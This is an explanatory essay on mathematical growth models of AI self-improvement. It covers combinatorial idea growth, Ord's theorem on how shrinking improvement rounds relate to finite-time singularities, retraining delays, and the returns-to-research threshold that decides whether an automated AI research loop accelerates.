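Growth is faster if the new designs can themselves serve as components. Economists have studied this case since *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998), which compared research to an agricultural station that breeds new plant varieties by crossing old ones. Every successful cross can be crossed again, just as new ideas can be combined to produce more ideas.

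*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, gives an example in which 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of pairs are viable, researchers who test them all end the first period with 149 ideas. These form 6,076 new pairs, and testing those brings the total to 210 ideas. The early growth looks roughly exponential. By the fifth period, 1.6 million pairs are left to test, and one period later there are 153 million.

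The number of pairs is about half the square of the number of ideas. Once growth takes off, the stock of ideas in each period is therefore roughly the square of the previous period's stock, multiplied by a constant less than one. This is double-exponential growth, which is much faster than factorial growth. In continuous time, the same rule is the power law with p = 2, the equation that human population followed for two thousand years.

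Allowing combinations of any size makes growth faster still. M objects can form 2^M − M − 1 combinations of two or more. In *The TAP equation* (2022), Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues let a fixed share of these become new objects at each step. If the share is 100%, two objects become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38, because the current total becomes an exponent at each step. The total is finite at every step, but in any continuous-time version it reaches infinity on a finite date. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives that date for one such version, in which each additional starting object halves the time to reach infinity.

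Much smaller success rates delay this explosion without preventing it. If one combination in 10,000 succeeds, a stock that starts with two objects takes 7,800 steps to explode, and almost nothing seems to happen for most of that time. Cortês and colleagues also made large combinations harder than small ones by dividing the success rate by a fixed factor for each extra element. This lengthened the wait roughly in proportion to the factor, but the explosion still happened. Discarding obsolete objects prevented it only when losses outweighed growth from the start, and then the whole stock died out.

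In one of their variants, an object can also give rise to a new one on its own, as when an engineer modifies an invention without borrowing from any other. With a modification rate of 1% per step and a success rate of one in a million for combinations, the number of objects grows almost perfectly exponentially for about 210 steps and then explodes, with essentially no sign beforehand. For forecasting, this means that a long run of exponential data is compatible with a combinatorial process that has yet to take over, although the same data fit an ordinary exponential equally well.

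Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use such a model to explain the Industrial Revolution. They argue that people have combined and modified existing goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and that this process was certain to produce a sudden takeoff eventually, after a long period of slow growth. The model fits the takeoff better than the period after it. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that income per person has grown at a remarkably constant rate for a hundred years, when the number of possible combinations should have been exploding.

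### How testing pulls growth back to exponential

Weitzman argued that a combination of ideas has no value until someone has worked out whether it is any good. He thought the limit on growth lies in our capacity to process ideas into usable form, and "not so much in our ability to generate new ideas."

The essay assumes that each test costs $1 million. At that price, the output of the United States in 2020, $21 trillion, would have paid for 21 million tests. In the fifth period of the example, testing all 1.6 million pairs takes less than a tenth of that output, and growth can keep accelerating. In the sixth period there are 153 million pairs, and most of them go untested. From then on, the number of new ideas depends on how many tests the economy can afford. If the economy spends a fixed share of its output on tests, a fixed share of tests succeeds, and output is proportional to the number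 of ideas, then new ideas arrive in proportion to existing ones and growth is exponential (dA/dt = kA, where A is the number of ideas).

This result requires a constant success rate. If combinations become harder to get right as they get more complicated, growth can slow and even stop. If something makes good combinations easier to find, such as AI that gets better at identifying them, growth can remain faster than exponential, and in some of Weitzman's cases it reaches infinity.

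In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) derives exponential growth differently. Ideas differ in quality, and the economy uses only the best one it has found. Jones treats each combination of N ingredients as a recipe, so there are 2^N recipes, and draws each recipe's productivity at random from a distribution with a thin tail, in which very good results are extremely rare. For example, on a standard bell curve, a researcher needs about two tries to beat a productivity of 0, six to beat 1, and more than three million to beat 5.

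If the productivity of recipes follows an exponential distribution, the best of K recipes improves only in proportion to log K. N ingredients can be combined into K = 2^N recipes, so log K is proportional to N. The exponential growth in the number of recipes is offset by the exponentially increasing difficulty of finding a better one, so productivity grows exactly as fast as the number of ingredients. In Jones's model, that number grows exponentially because the population of researchers does.

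The balance no longer holds with a heavier tail, such as a Pareto tail, where the share of recipes above a given productivity falls only as a power of that productivity. The best recipe then improves as a power of K, and its logarithm rises in proportion to N. Adding one ingredient per period gives exponential growth, a case that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pablo Azar studied. Adding ingredients at a rate that rises like log n would give a factorial, or a fixed power of one. This other route to factorial growth requires both a heavy tail and a slowly rising flow of ingredients.

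Jones's evidence favours thin tails. If good ideas come from a Pareto tail, a constant flow of valuable new ones can sustain exponential growth. With a thin tail, each valuable idea is a smaller improvement, so the flow must rise exponentially. The annual numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen substantially, as a thin tail would require. But these counts also depend on patent law and the rewards for publishing, so they measure valuable ideas only indirectly. They also cover the whole economy, and nobody has shown which kind of tail AI research has.

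Jones also assumes that researchers can sort through an astronomical number of recipes with little effort and work seriously only on the promising ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* observes that if examining each recipe took resources, progress would slow, because resources grow exponentially at best while the number of recipes to examine grows faster. The mathematician Henri Poincaré gave some reason to think that such easy sorting is possible when he reported that useless combinations hardly ever entered the inventor's mind. The key question is how far this ability extends as the number of ideas grows.

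*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) models discovery as a search through combinations of existing ideas. Out of a stock of A ideas, one researcher has access to A^φ, with φ between 0 and 1, and so faces 2^(A^φ) possible combinations. A second parameter, θ, is the elasticity of discoveries with respect to combinations when there are very many of them. If θ is zero, discoveries rise only in proportion to A^φ, and the economy settles into exponential growth driven by a growing population. If θ stays fixed at any value above zero, the pace of discovery eventually outgrows every power of A, so the growth rate rises without limit and A reaches infinity on a finite date.

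The rise in the growth rate can come very late. With φ = 0.5, θ = 0.01, a constant number of researchers and the remaining constants set to 1, the growth rate falls from 7% per period when A is 100 to 1% when A is 10,000. Over that range, ideas clearly appear to be getting harder to find. The growth rate then returns to 10% when A is one million and exceeds three million percent when A is ten million.

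Agrawal and colleagues rule this out by assuming that θ falls to zero as A grows, because the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any search technology. A better AI tool can raise θ for a while, which speeds up growth and leaves the economy with more knowledge, but it doesn't change the long-run growth rate. They find the assumption appealing partly because unlimited growth rates would be incompatible with any reasonable growth model, so their model returns to exponential growth by assumption. The size of the search space also supports the assumption. With only 266 ideas, there are already about 10^80 combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and no searcher could examine them one at a time. It is still an open question how many of them a good searcher can safely ignore.

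AI research has the same structure. Twenty optional changes to a training method allow about a million combinations, and a twenty-first adds another million. If A doubles on fixed hardware, a laboratory can run roughly twice as many experiments of a given size, but a single new technique doubles the number of combinations to try. Experiments soon become the scarce input, and growth stays faster than exponential only if each experiment yields more as A rises.

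AI could increase that yield. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), predictive models can already rank candidate molecules, materials and designs before anyone tests them. The same literature review warns that researchers with similar AI tools may converge on the same ideas and duplicate one another's work. Thousands of copies of one AI system would be an extreme case of this. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research agenda for self-improving AI, adds that the cost of validating improvements may rise as systems advance. If so, screening would have to improve faster than the cost of testing rises to produce any acceleration.

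## How the length of each improvement round limits growth

AI systems improve one another in discrete rounds. Human or AI researchers have to design a change, train a system that includes it, test the result and deploy it before the gain can speed up further research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, and the volume rises in steps of that length. Listeners often cannot hear steps that short, so a continuous equation describes the noise well enough. In AI research a step can last months or years, which changes the kinds of growth that are possible.

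### Why finitely many rounds cannot reach infinity

Let A(n) be the level after n rounds. If each round adds an amount that depends on the current level, then

A(n + 1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

After any finite number of rounds, A is finite because it is a finite starting level plus finitely many finite gains. Larger gains do not change this. With f(A) = A², the continuous equation reaches infinity at a finite time, but the version in rounds grows only double-exponentially. With f(A) = e^A, A is still finite after n rounds, although it is a tower of about n exponentials.

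A fixed delay has the same effect on smooth progress. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the usual model of AI research and, for illustration, sets λ (the effect of extra effort) to 1.40 and β (the effect of ideas getting harder to find) to 1.01. If efficiency starts out doubling every 4.5 months, the equation without a delay reaches infinity after 16.7 months. With any fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research, it never reaches infinity, and the logarithm of efficiency is eventually multiplied by λ/β, about 1.39, in each delay period. With a three-month delay, efficiency is eventually squared a little less than twice a year.

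### Ord's singularity theorem

The generation time, T(n), is how long round n takes. If no round can take less than some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, and A is finite on that date. A can reach infinity by a finite date only if the rounds keep getting shorter, with no minimum length.

Ord proves exactly when this happens. A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

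- The generation times add up to a finite total (ΣT(n) converges).
- The gains add up to infinity (the sum of A(n + 1) − A(n) diverges).

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date. Each gain is finite, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish before a definite date, and A passes every finite level by then.

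Ord's Zeno condition, named after the Greek philosopher's paradox about completing infinitely many steps, requires infinitely many improvement rounds to fit into a finite time. Rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on fail the condition, because their sum eventually passes any number. Rounds lasting 1/n^1.01 meet it, with a total of about 100.6. The two sequences are hard to tell apart from their running totals, which are 2.93 and 2.90 after ten rounds and 14.4 and 13.5 after a million.

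Larger gains per round cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord first combines the 1/n generation times with a loop that multiplies A by 2^A in every round. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then about 10^620 within 2.1 units of time, but it never reaches infinity in finite time. He then combines the 1/n^1.01 generation times with a loop that adds only 1/n to A in round n. In this case A reaches infinity in finite time, although one unit of time beforehand it is still only about 460.

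For most practical purposes, the loop that never reaches infinity is more explosive than the one that does. The theorem classifies growth by its behavior after infinitely many rounds, and Ord acknowledges that such classifications may not apply to a real process that stops at a finite level.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's shrinking rounds

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an early model of a loop that speeds itself up. In Ord's simplified version, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of computing speed doubles the speed of the AI researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total is

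2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, so computing speed reaches infinity after four years.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a fuller model that included spending. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on AI researchers. Then

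dc/dt = Rx and d(log x)/dt = 0.173c

The constant 0.173 makes computing power per dollar double every four years when c is 1, which was the actual rate at the time, and every two years when c reaches 2. R = 1 means that a year's spending at the initial prices would buy an AI community equal to the human one. Solomonoff calculated that c reaches infinity after 4.6 years at that level of spending, after 11.1 years with a tenth of it, and after 21.5 years with a hundredth. Spending has little effect in this model because most of the growth comes from the loop. Solomonoff expected the equations to break down as c approached infinity, and forecast only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years.

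These results hold only if faster thinking shortens every part of the work. Suppose that in the simplified version each doubling also requires three months of manufacturing that faster thinking can't shorten. Ten doublings then take 6.5 years instead of 4. After that, a doubling comes about every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth.

The roboticist Hans Moravec examined how much new knowledge must improve computers for growth to reach infinity in finite time. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, and found that growth reaches infinity once computers do the research. He thought this assumption was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. Growth still reached infinity when computing power rose only as the square of knowledge, but it was merely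 exponential when computing power rose in direct proportion to knowledge.

Whether infinitely many rounds of improvement can finish in a finite time depends on how quickly the rounds get shorter. Suppose each generation of machines designs the next, and every design takes the same amount of thinking. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on of the first round's length, and the total time grows without limit. If it is n² times as fast, the rounds take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and infinitely many finish in about 1.64 times the length of the first round.

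Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the boundary between these cases. A speed-up of n·log n in round n is not enough to fit infinitely many rounds into a finite time, but n·(log n)² is. Similarly, n·log n·log(log n) is not enough, but n·log n·(log(log n))² is. Adding another nested logarithm always gets closer to the boundary, so there is no slowest speed-up that works.

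### Generation time and doubling time

Forecasters usually report a doubling time, which combines the length of a round with the size of its gain. Ord defines the doubling time for round n as the generation time divided by the number of doublings in that round. A one-second round that doubles A has the same doubling time as a two-second round that quadruples it.

A doubling time can therefore shrink because rounds get shorter or because gains get larger, but only shorter rounds can make A infinite in a finite time. Suppose A starts at 10 and each round takes three months and squares it.

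| Round | A at the end | Round length | Doublings in the round | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 months | 3.3 | 27 days |
| 2 | 10,000 | 3 months | 6.6 | 14 days |
| 3 | 100 million | 3 months | 13.3 | 7 days |
| 4 | 10^16 | 3 months | 26.6 | 3.4 days |

By round 10, two and a half years after the start, the doubling time is 77 minutes. It keeps halving forever, but A is finite at every date.

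In the simplified Solomonoff example, the doubling time also keeps halving, but it does so after every doubling, and A reaches infinity in four years. In the table, the number of doublings between halvings keeps growing. A shrinking doubling time is good evidence of accelerating growth, but by itself it is no reason to expect an infinity. *What Improves, Who Drives It* also notes that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next.

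### How long real rounds take

AI development involves many simultaneous improvement loops, and their generation times differ widely. The table combines rough figures from Ord and from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Post-training then adapts the model or sharpens particular skills, mainly through fine-tuning.

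| What improves | Rough length of one round |
|---|---|
| The basic technology for printing advanced chips | decades |
| The number of chip factories | years |
| Chip technology in existing factories | many months |
| A frontier model, through new pretraining | about 3 months |
| A model, through fine-tuning | days to months |
| The software around a model, such as prompts and tools | seconds to a day |

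A training run is only part of an improvement round. In March 2025, when frontier training took about three months, developers released new frontier models one to two years apart. Checking a result can also take longer than producing it. Li and colleagues give the example of 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated with an internal model and released on 6 October 2026. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error.

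The shortest loops could produce large gains. Forethought cites estimates that selected post-training improvements are each equivalent to multiplying effective compute by 5 to 30, and some take only a day to implement and test. Ord doubts that such loops can go far alone, because an agent that keeps redesigning the software around itself will probably soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stays the same. Progress then has to wait for the slower loops. Because growth depends so much on round lengths, Ord suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

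### Whether retraining blocks acceleration

Training time could limit a software intelligence explosion, because each new model has to be trained however fast research becomes. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training instead of making the model more capable. For example, if training takes two months and becomes 30 times as efficient, developers can use a factor of 10 to train a larger model and a factor of 3 to cut the run to 20 days.

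Eth and Davidson argue that runs could approach zero duration if each is somewhat shorter than the last. By Ord's theorem, this is not quite enough for growth to reach infinity in finite time. Runs of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a month and so on also approach zero duration, but their total is infinite. Making each run shorter than the last by a fixed percentage would be enough.

Davidson estimates this delay in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought. His central estimate is that software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software research doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which requires a sixth doubling. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer.

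Suppose that efficiency doubles every month at first, and that the pace doubles in a single jump after every five doublings without retraining, or every six with it. Without retraining, successive sets of doublings take 5, 2.5, 1.25 months and so on, for a total of 10 months. With retraining, they take 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, for a total of 12. The delay is proportionally much larger if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling were enough to double the pace without retraining, and two were needed with it, the total would go from 2 months to 4.

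Davidson's spreadsheet simulations gave longer delays. They start when AI has fully automated AI research and measure how long software then takes to reach infinity in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
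| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The simulations assume that software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025 while training still takes as long as it originally did. The 20% estimate instead assumes that developers have shortened training gradually as progress sped up. Retraining is therefore a larger obstacle if automation arrives suddenly. With a first run of 100 days, Davidson thinks an explosion is unlikely to finish within 10 months unless improvements that need no retraining are large.

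The reply depends on developers being able to spread training across many chips at once. If they cannot do this well enough, retraining could slow an explosion much more. Davidson also includes only research and training, and omits safety tests, human review and deployment, which more efficient algorithms do not automatically shorten. But he treats research and training as consecutive, and this part of the calculation overstates the delay because researchers can keep working while a model trains.

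Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, add that developers may find ways to improve models without long training runs, such as modifying parts of an existing system. They also point out that the length of a run is partly an economic choice. When progress is fast, a model that takes months to train may be outdated by the time it is finished, which favours shorter runs. But they concede that the alternatives may fail, and that research may not stay productive enough if developers also have to shorten every run.

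The argument shows that a three-month training run today does not rule out acceleration, but not that training times can shrink indefinitely. Ord expects them to reach a lower limit.

### What a minimum round length does

Once rounds stop getting shorter, how capability grows depends on the gain per round. A fixed amount per round gives linear growth, and a fixed percentage gives exponential growth. If the percentage keeps rising, growth stays super-exponential, as in factorial growth over rounds of equal length.

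Ord finds a fixed percentage quite plausible, and describes the phases that would follow. Human research first produces exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds shorten and growth is super-exponential for a while. When the rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose that each round doubles A, the first takes a year, and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before. Without a minimum length, A reaches infinity after ten years. With a minimum of one month, the rounds stop shortening after 9.2 years, when A is 17 million times its starting level. At ten years, A is about 8.6 billion times its starting level and is doubling every month.

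The two histories are identical for the first 9.2 years, so a forecaster could predict the minimum round length only by knowing which steps in a round are hard to shorten.

A ceiling on A is also hard to see from below. The simplest model is the logistic equation,

dA/dt = kA·(1 − A/K)

where K is the ceiling. When A is a thousandth of K, growth is only 0.1% slower than on the pure exponential. When A is a tenth of K it is 10% slower, and at half of K it is 50% slower. If A doubles every month, it climbs from a thousandth of the ceiling to a tenth in about seven months.

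Progress could be too fast to manage even if each round has a minimum length. Ord points out that AI could make research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve. A decade of progress at the human pace would then take one year.

### How much room for improvement remains

AI capability could hit a ceiling at several levels. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict some chaotic systems. Ord lists lower ceilings set by what a given amount of energy and matter can support, and by the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and training data. An intelligence explosion could also stall earlier because of flaws in the system that started it. There is therefore no reason to assume that all such explosions would end at the same level, or near perfect rationality.

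Training data could be an early limit, because much of its quality now comes from human work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that AI systems beyond human level would have to produce better data than any that exists, which would slow progress. But it argues that progress would not stop, because reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality.

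Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* roughly estimates how far effective compute could rise before it approached physical limits.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 18 |
| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| Chip production with all the sun's energy | 9 more | 32 |

Five of the twelve orders of magnitude in the software figure would come from matching the human brain's learning efficiency. Forethought assumes that training the first AI system to match top human experts takes 10^29 computing operations, and that a human brain learns with about 10^24. The other seven orders of magnitude are a very uncertain estimate of how far software could surpass the brain. If training that first system took only 10^27 operations, the total room for improvement would shrink by two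 orders of magnitude.

Chips could gain about two of the six orders of magnitude within the current type of technology. The rest would require approaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that conventional, irreversible computation must use.

Based on the recent relationship between efficiency and capability, Forethought estimates that the possible software gains, a rise of 12 orders of magnitude in efficiency, would improve capability by about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

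Together, this estimate and Davidson's calculation suggest how far training times might fall. If one doubling in every six goes into shorter training, 12 orders of magnitude of software improvement would make training 100 times as fast, cutting a three-month run to about 22 hours. Software improvement would reach its limit long before training time came close to zero.

The infinity in the model has little effect on how long this climb takes. Twelve orders of magnitude are about 40 doublings. In the illustration where efficiency first doubles every month and the pace doubles after every six doublings, the climb takes 11.9 months, and reaching infinity takes 12. If each doubling took at least a week, the climb would take about 15.5 months. If each took at least a month, it would take more than three years.

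## The return on research that the feedback loop needs

In the model dA/dt = kA^p, the AI research feedback loop accelerates if p is above 1, which happens when extra research effort speeds up progress more than running out of easy ideas slows it down.

### Jones's equation for ideas

The usual starting point is an equation by Charles Jones, the economist who later modelled ideas as recipes. In many growth models of the early 1990s, a larger research workforce permanently raised the growth rate of the whole economy. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicted this, and proposed a modified model. Applied to AI, its central equation is

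(dA/dt)/A = δ·L^λ·A^(−β)

The left side is the percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and the constant δ sets how productive research effort L is.

The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's results and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, ten times as many researchers make progress only about four times as fast.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and A rises a hundredfold, the same researchers can achieve only a tenth of the earlier growth rate. They add ten times as much to A each year as before, but this is a smaller percentage of the larger A. Earlier discoveries can also help researchers make later ones, so β is a net effect and could in principle be negative. Cunningham and colleagues report that β is clearly positive in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

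### Why human research needs a growing workforce

With a fixed number of human researchers, L is constant and the growth rate falls as A rises. The equation becomes a power law with p = 1 − β. If efficiency starts by doubling every year and β is 0.5, then after ten years A has risen only 20-fold and is growing by 17% a year.

To keep the growth rate steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of efficiency therefore requires β/λ doublings of research effort. Ten years of annual doublings raise A by a factor of 1,024, and the extra effort they require depends heavily on λ:

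| λ | β | Research effort needed after ten years, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 5,800 times |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,024 times |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 320 times |

In the long run, efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. This is why Jones concluded that long-run economic growth depends on population growth, which supplies the researchers. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold, but Chan and colleagues calculate that a fully automated AI research workforce would grow that much within months or years, even at the current pace of efficiency gains.

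### Replacing human labour with AI labour

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing hardware, C. If efficiency doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is

L = C·A

Putting this into Jones's equation and multiplying both sides by A gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the power law again, with k = δ·C^λ and

p = 1 + λ − β

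Efficiency changes the difficulty of the next improvement, which contributes 1 − β to the exponent, and adds AI labour, which contributes λ. Cunningham and colleagues add up such contributions in the same way in their more general model and find self-sustaining acceleration when the total exceeds 1. Here that requires λ to be greater than β.

The workforce figures above show why this is the boundary. When efficiency has risen 1,024-fold, a fixed stock of hardware supplies 1,024 times as much AI labour. If λ is 0.4, steady growth would require 5,800 times as much, so progress slows. If λ is 0.6, steady growth would require only 320 times as much, and the surplus labour speeds progress up.

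The next table follows the loop itself over time. In each case β is 0.5 and efficiency initially doubles every year.

| | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent p | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| A after 1 year | 1.95 | 2 | 2.05 |
| A after 5 years | 20 | 32 | 70 |
| A after 10 years | 194 | 1,024 | 135,000 |
| A after 14 years | 880 | 16,400 | 1.9 quadrillion |
| A reaches infinity | never | never | after 14.4 years |

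After one year, the three efficiency levels are still within about 5% of one another. After ten years, efficiency doubles every 20 months in the slowest case and every 3.7 months in the fastest. A forecaster who is unsure whether λ is 0.4 or 0.6 therefore cannot say whether the loop will slow down or run away, even if they know β and the current growth rate exactly.

Holding hardware fixed makes the condition stricter than it would be in practice. If C grows by a constant percentage and r is below 1, efficiency eventually grows exponentially, at λ/(β − λ) times the growth rate of hardware. With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.5, efficiency grows four times as fast as hardware. If λ equals β, growing hardware makes efficiency grow double-exponentially instead of exponentially.

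### What r measures

Researchers usually state the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, known as the returns to software research. The loop accelerates when r is above 1. If research effort has been growing exponentially for a long time, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles. With a constant workforce, that number is 1/β, whatever λ is.

Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, explain the threshold with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and each doubling lets the same hardware run twice as many researchers. If every doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.125, and the infinite series finishes in 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the loop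 accelerates as long as each doubling needs fewer than twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce has doubled. The value of r is 0.63 in the first example and 1.71 in the second.

The ratio r and the exponent p are different numbers, although the threshold for both is 1. They are related by

p = 1 + λ(1 − 1/r)

so two fields of research with the same r can accelerate at different speeds:

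| r | λ | β | p | Time to infinity, starting from a doubling each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 14.4 years |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 8.7 years |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.40 | 3.6 years |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.2 years |

If ideas do get harder to find and λ is at most 1, p can never exceed 2, but r can be any size. With λ at 0.6 and r at 3, mistaking r for the exponent p would make the model reach infinity in nine months instead of 3.6 years. The mistake is easy to make because Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for the exponent.

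Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. Forethought gives the example of a loop with r = 0.7 whose first doubling of efficiency takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about 30-fold in a little under a year.

### The jump in effort at automation

The three-case example assumes that AI takes over research at the pace people had already reached, but the switch could greatly increase research effort. If effort jumps by a factor J at the moment of automation, the growth rate jumps by a factor J^λ, and the time to infinity shrinks by the same factor. The threshold stays the same because the jump changes k but not p.

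| Jump in effort | Time to infinity if λ = 0.6 | Rise in A in the first year if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14.4 years | 1.95-fold |
| 10-fold | 3.6 years | 5-fold |
| 100-fold | 11 months | 38-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 2.7 months | 1,700-fold |

The last column describes a loop that is slowing down. If the jump is large enough, even that loop would fit many years of progress at the old pace into the first year, so the size of the jump could matter more in that year than the sign of λ − β.

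A thousandfold jump in research effort is conceivable on current hardware. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers once AI systems reach expert level, if those systems need about as much computation to run as today's. But the first systems to reach that level may need far more. Forethought considers a case in which an AI system needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of a human expert's thinking. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, and research effort would hardly increase.

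Eth and Davidson roughly guess that automation would cut the doubling time of AI software from about six months to one or two. With λ at 0.6, this 3-fold to 6-fold speed-up corresponds to a 6-fold to 20-fold increase in effort. AI is also likely to take over research gradually, so part of the speed-up would come before full automation.

### What the derivation assumes

Replacing L with C·A requires AI labour to replace human labour completely. If people still have to do some tasks, their labour does not grow with A, and the effective λ can fall as AI labour becomes plentiful.

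The feedback loop also requires that no other input be scarce. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, derives the same threshold in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* but warns that the model counts only thinking as an input. Experiments probably matter a lot too, and better software may not greatly reduce the resources they need. In that case, the model overstates how easily software alone could produce runaway growth.

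A doubling of efficiency also has to double the amount of useful research labour. Suppose a 1% rise in A adds only 0.5% to useful labour. Then p is 1 + 0.5λ − β, and r has to be above 2 for acceleration. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the loop would then have an exponent of 0.8 and slow down. In L = C·A, A is the efficiency of running AI researchers, whereas many measurements track the efficiency of training a system. Epoch AI notes that its data on image recognition measure training efficiency and its data on reinforcement learning measure how much experience a system needs, so neither fits the equation exactly.

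Considering only efficiency may also understate what the loop can do. AI systems could work on making their successors more intelligent as well as more efficient, and would presumably choose the better mix of the two. Ord therefore regards the model as something of a lower bound.

The exponents λ and β must stay constant throughout the growth, which may be the hardest assumption to defend. Evidence on λ comes from human workforces that grew gradually, and it may not apply to a thousandfold jump in workforce size. Such a jump would speed up progress about 63-fold if λ were 0.6, but only about 8-fold if λ were 0.3.

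Developers can use the extra efficiency to run more copies of an AI researcher or to make each copy think faster, and running more copies creates more duplication. Yudkowsky argued that speed is worth more than numbers because a fast processor can imitate many slow ones, but the reverse isn't always true. If every step of research sped up together, λ would be 1, but that requires training runs and experiments to speed up too.

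Eth and Davidson defend a constant r partly by comparison with transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell by a steady percentage for each doubling of cumulative production, for decades and over several orders of magnitude. They also argue that if a field contains many independent problems whose difficulty varies over orders of magnitude, each doubling of effort should solve roughly the same number of new ones. If each solution improves software by a similar percentage, efficiency doubles a fixed number of times for each doubling of effort.

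They admit that this evidence is mostly speculative or indirect, and that an error here could overturn their analysis. Production experience differs from research effort, and spending on transistor and solar research rose exponentially over the same decades. They also expect r to fall eventually, reaching zero at the physical limit of what software can do on fixed hardware.

If r fell to 1, growth would stop accelerating but keep the speed it had already reached. In the case with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, efficiency reaches 1,000 times its starting level after 7.2 years. If β then rose to 0.6, growth would become exponential, with efficiency doubling every six months, compared with every year at the start.

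### Yudkowsky's returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky used k as a metaphor for the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", borrowing it from the neutron multiplication factor of a 1942 nuclear reactor. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and AI can reinvest its gains quickly.

The comparison with a reactor is inexact because k = 1 and r = 1 are different thresholds. With a constant k above 1, a reaction grows exponentially, however large k is. In the equation for AI research, growth is exponential at r = 1, and the percentage growth rate rises over time if r is above 1. A reaction with k below 1 dies out or levels off, but a research loop with r below 1 keeps growing without limit at a falling percentage rate.

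In Yudkowsky's argument for the fizzle, the loop levels off almost at once. He assumes that w units of work on self-improvement yield a gain of log w. Starting with 1,000 units, the gain is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the gain to 6.915, and further rounds add practically nothing. By contrast, the loop with r = 0.8 in the three-case example raises efficiency 194-fold in ten years.

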